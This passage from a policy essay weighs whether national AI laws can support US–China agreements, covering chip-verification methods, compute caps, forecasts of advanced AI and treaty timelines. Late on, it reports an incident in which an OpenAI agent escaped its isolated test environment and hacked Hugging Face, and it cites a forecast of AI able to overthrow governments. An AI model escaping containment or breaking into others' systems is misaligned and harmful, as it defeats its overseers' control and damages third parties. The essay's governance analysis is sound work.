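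The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, relies on Bessent's account alone. The agreement would extend the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons to all major military operations. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it will work. The agreement also covers only the military use of AI, so a country could honor it fully while training models as fast as it liked.

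It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. EconoTimes still described it as due on November 17, and the Reuters account of what Bessent brought back from Shenzhen doesn't mention it. Trump and Xi could have met in Shenzhen without officials and technical experts holding the separate dialogue. They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether any national rule played a part

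Little in the public record suggests that transparency rules helped bring about these talks. Bessent came closest to describing a link on November 10, when he said the two countries expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Both governments have testing experience to share, China from its security assessments and the United States from CAISI's tests, but that experience does not come from the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

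Those laws can't do much to make American requests more credible either, because states passed them and the federal government, which negotiates with China, wants Congress to override them. A Chinese official would learn more about Washington's intentions from Trump's speech in Shenzhen than from SB 53. A federal law would help more, because the government asking for a rule abroad would have accepted one at home.

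The export controls on chips are the national rules with the most bargaining value. The Commerce Department tightened them on November 16, three days before the presidents met, and Bessent said afterward that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition. American officials have not said that they offered to relax the controls in return for limits on AI.

The incident channel is the one place where the text of existing laws could help right away. The two governments need a definition of a serious incident, and California's SB 53 has one. However, that definition leaves out most thefts of models, and the law's normal 15-day reporting deadline is far too slow for warning another country. California is allowed to pass incident reports on to the federal government, which could then alert Beijing. There is no sign that anyone has proposed this, and a warning system would not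 itself be an international limit on AI.

### What checking a limit would take

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from the premise that whether an AI agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether each country can tell if the others are complying. Verifying a limit on development means finding the chips, learning what the declared ones are used for, and looking for any that a country has hidden. Inspectors also have to detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

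Suppose a treaty banned using more than 10^27 operations to train a model, ten times the threshold in the American laws. The table shows how long a secret project would need to exceed that limit if its chips are as fast as Nvidia H100s and run at 40 percent of peak speed. The shares are based on China having about 2 million such chips, as Epoch AI's estimates imply.

| Hidden chips | Share of China's supply | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
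|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1% | About 4 years |
| 100,000 | 5% | About 290 days |
| 400,000 | 20% | About 72 days |

If inspectors could account for 99 percent of the chips, a hidden project would be slow enough that they would have a good chance of finding it. If they could account for only 80 percent, the project could finish between two quarterly visits. Nobody outside China can account for close to 80 percent today. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips have been smuggled, and the 1.3 million chips separating those estimates could reach the limit in about 22 days. Better training methods would make hidden projects harder to catch, because a cheater could produce a dangerous model with fewer operations.

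Verifying a limit requires knowing how chips are used as well as where they are, since a data center that serves customers by day could train a forbidden model at night. Foreign inspectors could check the models and training records, but Chatham House argues that China cannot accept third-party access to confidential weights and training processes. American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either. Verification therefore needs methods that show whether a country is keeping to the limit while revealing as little else as possible.

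Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes one such method, proposed by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. An auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips and measures how quickly they return solutions. A late response may mean the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. The test does not show the auditor what the chip is computing. In a data center full of paying customers, though, chips doing legitimate work would often be busy too, so the auditor would need another way to tell serving a model from training one.

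### Which parts national law could supply

Nuclear inspections partly answer the objection that domestic reports prove nothing. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must keep national accounts of their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare those accounts with their own measurements. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's samples showed that it had done so several times. North Korea's records were false, but they gave the inspectors a specific claim to test.

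National AI rules could serve the same purpose if they required the right information. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes that governments require developers to give notice before large training runs, describe their security, report large data centers and foreign cloud-computing jobs, and share safety test results. These duties would grow stricter over time. For example, developers who at first only had to give notice of a training run could later need official approval for it, and reports on how data centers use their chips could lead to inspections.

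| What inspectors need to know | What Belfield would require at home | What the law requires in late 2026 | What a rival would still have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Reports on large data centers | No general register; a new US rule makes some overseas data centers identify their users | Physical counts, sales and import records |
| Which large models are coming | Notice before training, later approval | EU: notice within two weeks of knowing a model will cross its threshold | Whether the list is complete |
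| What the chips are doing | Anonymized usage reports, later audits | Nothing comparable in the state laws | Readings from devices that both sides trust |
| What finished models can do | Test results, later outside tests | Published summaries in California; fuller reports to the EU | Its own tests |
| Whether there are secret projects | Inspections for tampered or diverted chips | Whistleblower protection in California | Satellite images, intelligence |

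Lawmakers have done the most about finished models and the least about chips, even though chips would matter most for verifying a cap on training. SB 53's whistleblower protections are also less useful to a rival country than they appear, because they cover an employee who warns American authorities, while one who took the same warning to the Chinese embassy could be prosecuted for spying. A treaty could create an international office to receive such reports and oblige each country to protect the people who make them.

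Some of Belfield's starting points no longer exist. In 2024, President Biden's executive order required American developers to tell the federal government about their largest training runs, but the order has since been rescinded. National rules can only provide records for a future treaty if they last, and a new president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office. The state laws have a firmer legal basis but don't require developers to provide that information.

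### A nuclear model for AI

Belfield proposes building international bodies on top of domestic rules. An International AI Agency, modeled on the IAEA, would harmonize national regulations and monitor whether countries enforced them. A Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the NPT, would stop countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also train the largest models in a joint project. Belfield expects this to take years or decades but argues that each step creates pressure for the next. For example, a company that submits to audits will want its competitors to face them too.

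The whole plan depends on national rules, because without them the agency would have nothing to certify. It also depends, as Belfield acknowledges, on AI progress continuing to require enormous amounts of computing power. If a small cluster could train a dangerous model, a system for tracking large clusters would miss it.

The nuclear comparison is weakest for the United States and China, because the NPT mainly restrains countries without nuclear weapons and lets five countries keep theirs with few mandatory inspections. An AI agreement on that pattern would constrain countries like Brazil and Saudi Arabia while the two countries that do nearly all frontier development kept racing. Belfield's agency could inspect the leaders too, but only with their consent. The plan for the allied project leaves agreements with adversaries until its final phase, whereas people who expect advanced AI soon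 would want the agreement with China first.

The main incentive to join would be access to advanced chips, which looks less attractive now than it did in 2024. China's government has held up imports of H200s that Washington was willing to license, and Bessent remarked on the "paucity of orders" as China tries to build its own chips. Beijing might be more willing to import Nvidia's best chips, which the United States has not offered, but access to foreign chips becomes less valuable as Chinese factories improve.

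## Which effects could arrive in time

Belfield expects the steps toward a nuclear-style system for AI to take years or decades. Whether that is too slow depends on when advanced AI arrives, and prominent forecasts range from 2027 to 2050.

### What the forecasts are about

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", forecasts one of the earliest arrival dates for advanced AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one of the two. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

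Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helps with the research. METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Simple extrapolations from this and other data give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given such a speedup less than a 4 percent chance, and Lifland and colleagues do not yet know why it was wrong.

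The group's forecasts also change a lot. A forum post, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), notes that the group's researchers pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Because these forecasts can shift by more than a year in a quarter, they are a poor reason to give up on a measure that takes two years.

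Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He discussed this with Kokotajlo on a podcast by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent. Their views on this are much closer than the 13-year gap between their dates for full automation suggests.

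The latest date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. The survey asked when most of its panel would agree that AI could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. After including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the probability reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s.

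The panel may have underestimated near-term progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

The forecasts of 2027, 2040 and 2050 concern different events, and none of these forecasters has proposed their average, 2039, as a date for any event. One person could believe all three forecasts. AI might take over research inside one company in 2027, a shortage of robots and factories might delay full automation until 2040, and most of a panel might not agree until 2050 that the occupational milestone had passed. The forecasts also have different conditions. One is conditional on no deliberate slowdown, and another on the event happening this century.

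The research milestone matters most for judging national rules, because a lead of a few months could become permanent soon after it. Paul Christiano, who used to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, also expects this could happen quickly. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

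### From first step to legal effect

The table counts from the introduction of a bill, the proposal of a regulation, or the start of formal talks.

| Measure | First formal step | Signed or adopted | Legal effect | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
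| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US federal) | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 4 years 11 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 5 years 8 months |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6 years 6 months |
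| Montreal Protocol | January 1982 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 7 years |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes online platforms remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. It passed the House with only two votes against, so its timeline is an optimistic estimate of how fast Congress might act on frontier AI. If the new Congress introduced a frontier AI bill in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, the president could sign it in December 2027, and its main duties would begin a year later. Contested bills can take much longer. The Nixon administration proposed what became the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1971, and Congress passed it in 1976. Congress can move far faster in an emergency. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

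The European figure overstates how long the EU needed to regulate frontier models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" to its negotiating position in June 2023, and the final version took effect 26 months later. The AI Office got its enforcement powers a year after that.

China has moved faster than any of them. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final Interim Measures took effect that August. Under its procedures, Beijing could therefore adopt rules on catastrophic risks within months.

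The four treaties took between five and seven years, so talks that began in January 2027 and moved at the same speed would produce a binding agreement between the end of 2031 and the start of 2034. These durations depend partly on the choice of starting date. Talks on the Montreal Protocol itself, rather than on the framework convention before it, began only in December 1986, about two years before the protocol took effect. The comparison also includes only treaties in force, so it leaves out failures. Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in less than three years and opened it for signature in 1996, but it has still not entered into force.

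### Agreements made in weeks or months

Some agreements on dangerous technology have come much faster. The United States and Russia opened formal talks on the New START nuclear treaty in May 2009, and it took effect in February 2011 with inspections on both sides. They could move quickly because they already had definitions, inspection methods and experienced inspectors from the first START treaty, which took nine years to negotiate. This is good evidence that existing arrangements save time, although these came from an earlier treaty and not from national law.

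A narrow subject also helps a treaty take effect quickly. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, diplomats took less than four weeks to draft a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. It was in force by the end of October. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how countries regulate reactors, took effect ten years later.

Informal arrangements can avoid ratification. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and had it working by the end of August. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy many of its short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Neither promise came with inspections, and outsiders never confirmed that Russia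 had made all the cuts it promised.

Washington and Beijing also agreed quickly on an AI incident channel. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials on September 20 and left chip export controls out of the proposal. The White House announced an agreement on September 25, and China confirmed it the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The agreement came five days after the proposal but followed months of preparation, since Trump and Xi had agreed in May to begin government talks on AI.

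Setting up the channel could take longer than agreeing to it. The US–China Board of Trade is a useful comparison because it also came out of a 2026 summit and is less contentious. Ng (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the presidents established the board after their May summit and that it first met on November 13. At the same pace, the AI channel would start work around March 2027.

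### What could operate by when

These durations suggest which effects of national rules could arrive before advanced AI does.

| Effect | AI arrives in 1–2 years | In about 5 years | In 15 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Yes, if officials read the reports and act on them | Yes, with audits in Illinois as well | Yes, if legislators keep the definitions current |
| Direct constraint on developers at home | Only through existing powers or an emergency law | Yes, if Congress passes a law by about 2029 | Yes, if the law survives changes of government |
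| Copying abroad | Unlikely, unless a government already wants the rule | Plausible among allies; in China, only if its leaders fear their own developers' models | Time is no obstacle, but motive still could be |
| Support for an agreement | For a hotline or parallel pledges, if leaders want them | For a treaty with inspections, if talks start soon or move as fast as New START | Yes, if national records and inspectors last that long |

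Early warning is the only effect current laws could produce within a year or two without another government decision. The warning would still be incomplete, because the Illinois audits start after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to have replaced the best researchers.

Direct constraints could take effect just as quickly, since the export-control directive of June 2026 took two models off the market within days. Lifland and colleagues want a much larger constraint, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

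Security rules could soon affect foreign developers without their consent. Christiano argues that laboratories should stop making algorithmic progress until they can protect their model weights and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while it was still improving. Lifland and colleagues also worry about theft. A national law that set a minimum security standard, which SB 53 does not, would slow a rival that depended on theft.

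### What a delay costs

Suppose a measure is worth *B* if it takes effect before AI automates research, and nothing if it comes later. If *p* is the chance that the AI arrives first, the measure's expected value is

(1 − *p*) × *B*.

An agreement that needs four years keeps half the value it would have with unlimited time for someone who thinks AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving sooner, and a tenth for someone who puts the chance at 90 percent. Assuming the chance of arrival is the same every year, one can calculate how much value other measures keep from the time they need.

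| Time the measure needs | Even odds of AI within four years | 90% odds within four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 84% | 56% |
| 2 years | 71% | 32% |
| 4 years | 50% | 10% |
| 8 years | 25% | 1% |

Short timelines therefore reduce the value of every measure, but they reduce the value of slow ones most. If advanced AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within four years, an agreement that takes four years to come into effect has to remove about 1.7 times as much risk as a law that takes one year to be worth the same. If the chance is 90 percent, the agreement has to remove 5.6 times as much.

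Delay can change a government's priorities. Take the country in the earlier illustration that faces a 15 percent risk from developers at home and 5 percent from those abroad. Suppose a law that takes one year would halve the risk from developers at home, and an international agreement that takes four years would halve the risk from all developers. Before accounting for delay, the law removes 7.1 percentage points of risk and the agreement removes 9.4. After discounting for the chance that advanced AI arrives first, the law is worth more. It removes 6.0 points against the agreement's 4.7 if the chance of arrival within four years is 50 percent, and 4.0 against 0.9 if that chance is 90 percent.

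For the country that faces a 5 percent risk from home and a 15 percent risk from abroad, the law removes only 2.1 percentage points. If the chance of early arrival is 50 percent, the law is worth 1.8 points and the agreement 4.7, so this country should care more about the agreement. If the chance is 90 percent, the law is worth 1.2 points and the agreement 0.9. Very short timelines can therefore make a weak national law more valuable than an agreement, even for a country that faces most of its danger from abroad. The law still wouldn't be enough, since most of the risk would remain.

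The assumption that a late measure is useless is probably too strict. Erdil doubts that automating research would set off a runaway feedback loop if the supply of chips stayed fixed. If Erdil is right, governments could still accomplish something in the years after AI took over research.

Policy can also change when advanced AI arrives. If every frontier developer stopped for one year, only three years of progress would occur during the four years an agreement needs. The chance that the agreement came in time would rise from 10 to 18 percent for the person with short timelines, and from 50 to 59 percent for the person with longer timelines. A pause by American companies alone would cause a shorter delay.

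### Whether a warning would speed up diplomacy

A frightening report from a developer might persuade governments to negotiate faster. If it cut a four-year negotiation to three, it would improve the odds of finishing in time as much as a one-year pause by everyone. Chernobyl suggests that a shock can produce a notification agreement within months, but limits on the dangerous activity took much longer.

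The closest case in AI is from July 2026, when an AI agent made by OpenAI escaped its isolated environment during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems (*OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed this on July 21. The same day, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the US and China already planned to meet, so the disclosure did not prompt the talks.

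The incident may have changed what the talks were about. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reports that by September 7 the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. The incident channel followed within three weeks. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump still said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The incident did not lead the two countries to limit anything, although Mehta (2026) wrote in *Out of Bounds* that it exposed deep flaws in the structures that oversee AI.

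A warning has had a clearer effect on policy inside the United States. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos led to the June executive order. CSIS adds that CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

None of these warnings came from a mandatory report. Hugging Face announced the break-in a week before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and Anthropic publicized Mythos by choice. In 1986, a Swedish power plant detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Under SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, OpenAI might not have had to report its agent's escape, because no one was reported hurt.

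Mandatory reporting could speed up diplomacy if it revealed something that would otherwise stay secret, such as a model used only for internal research, and if that information reached diplomats. But California keeps the reports it receives confidential, and its emergency office does not have to publish an anonymized annual summary until 2027. A warning can also make a race worse, because a government that learns how much AI has improved may decide to speed up.

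### Whether national laws displace an agreement

Work on state laws can take time away from work on a treaty, but it did not prevent the AI Futures Project from producing an international plan. This small group works on both domestic and international rules. It published "AI 2040: Plan A", which includes a proposed international agreement, in July, and an essay on domestic regulation on August 5. Its staff time was clearly limited: Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that their forecast came out late because they had been finishing the plan and the essay and improving their model.

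Governments mostly use different people to write national AI rules and to negotiate international limits. State legislators in California and New York can't negotiate with China. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, the two countries' trade negotiators now do most of the coordination on AI, whereas diplomats and science officials shaped the first round of talks. The trade negotiators therefore have to divide their time between AI, tariffs and farm exports. The consultant George Chen told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the governments may want to start with something easy.

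Displacement is more plausible in Congress, where a federal AI law and a treaty would need time from some of the same senators and staff. A treaty also needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate, though a president can make some international agreements without that approval. Advocacy groups also have to choose how much money to spend on each. Nobody appears to have measured how much work on national rules reduces work on international limits, or the reverse.

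National laws could also take the place of an international agreement by making the public feel that governments have dealt with the problem. So far there is little sign of this. AI workers published "Pacing the Frontier" three weeks after Illinois passed its law, and Anthropic supported the state laws but still called for negotiations with China later.

How much displacement would matter depends on the kind of agreement it delays. To someone who gives 90 percent odds of advanced AI within four years, it would matter little if work on SB 53's successors delayed a treaty that could not take effect before 2032, but a great deal if that work delayed a hotline or a mutual pause, which two presidents could agree on in weeks.
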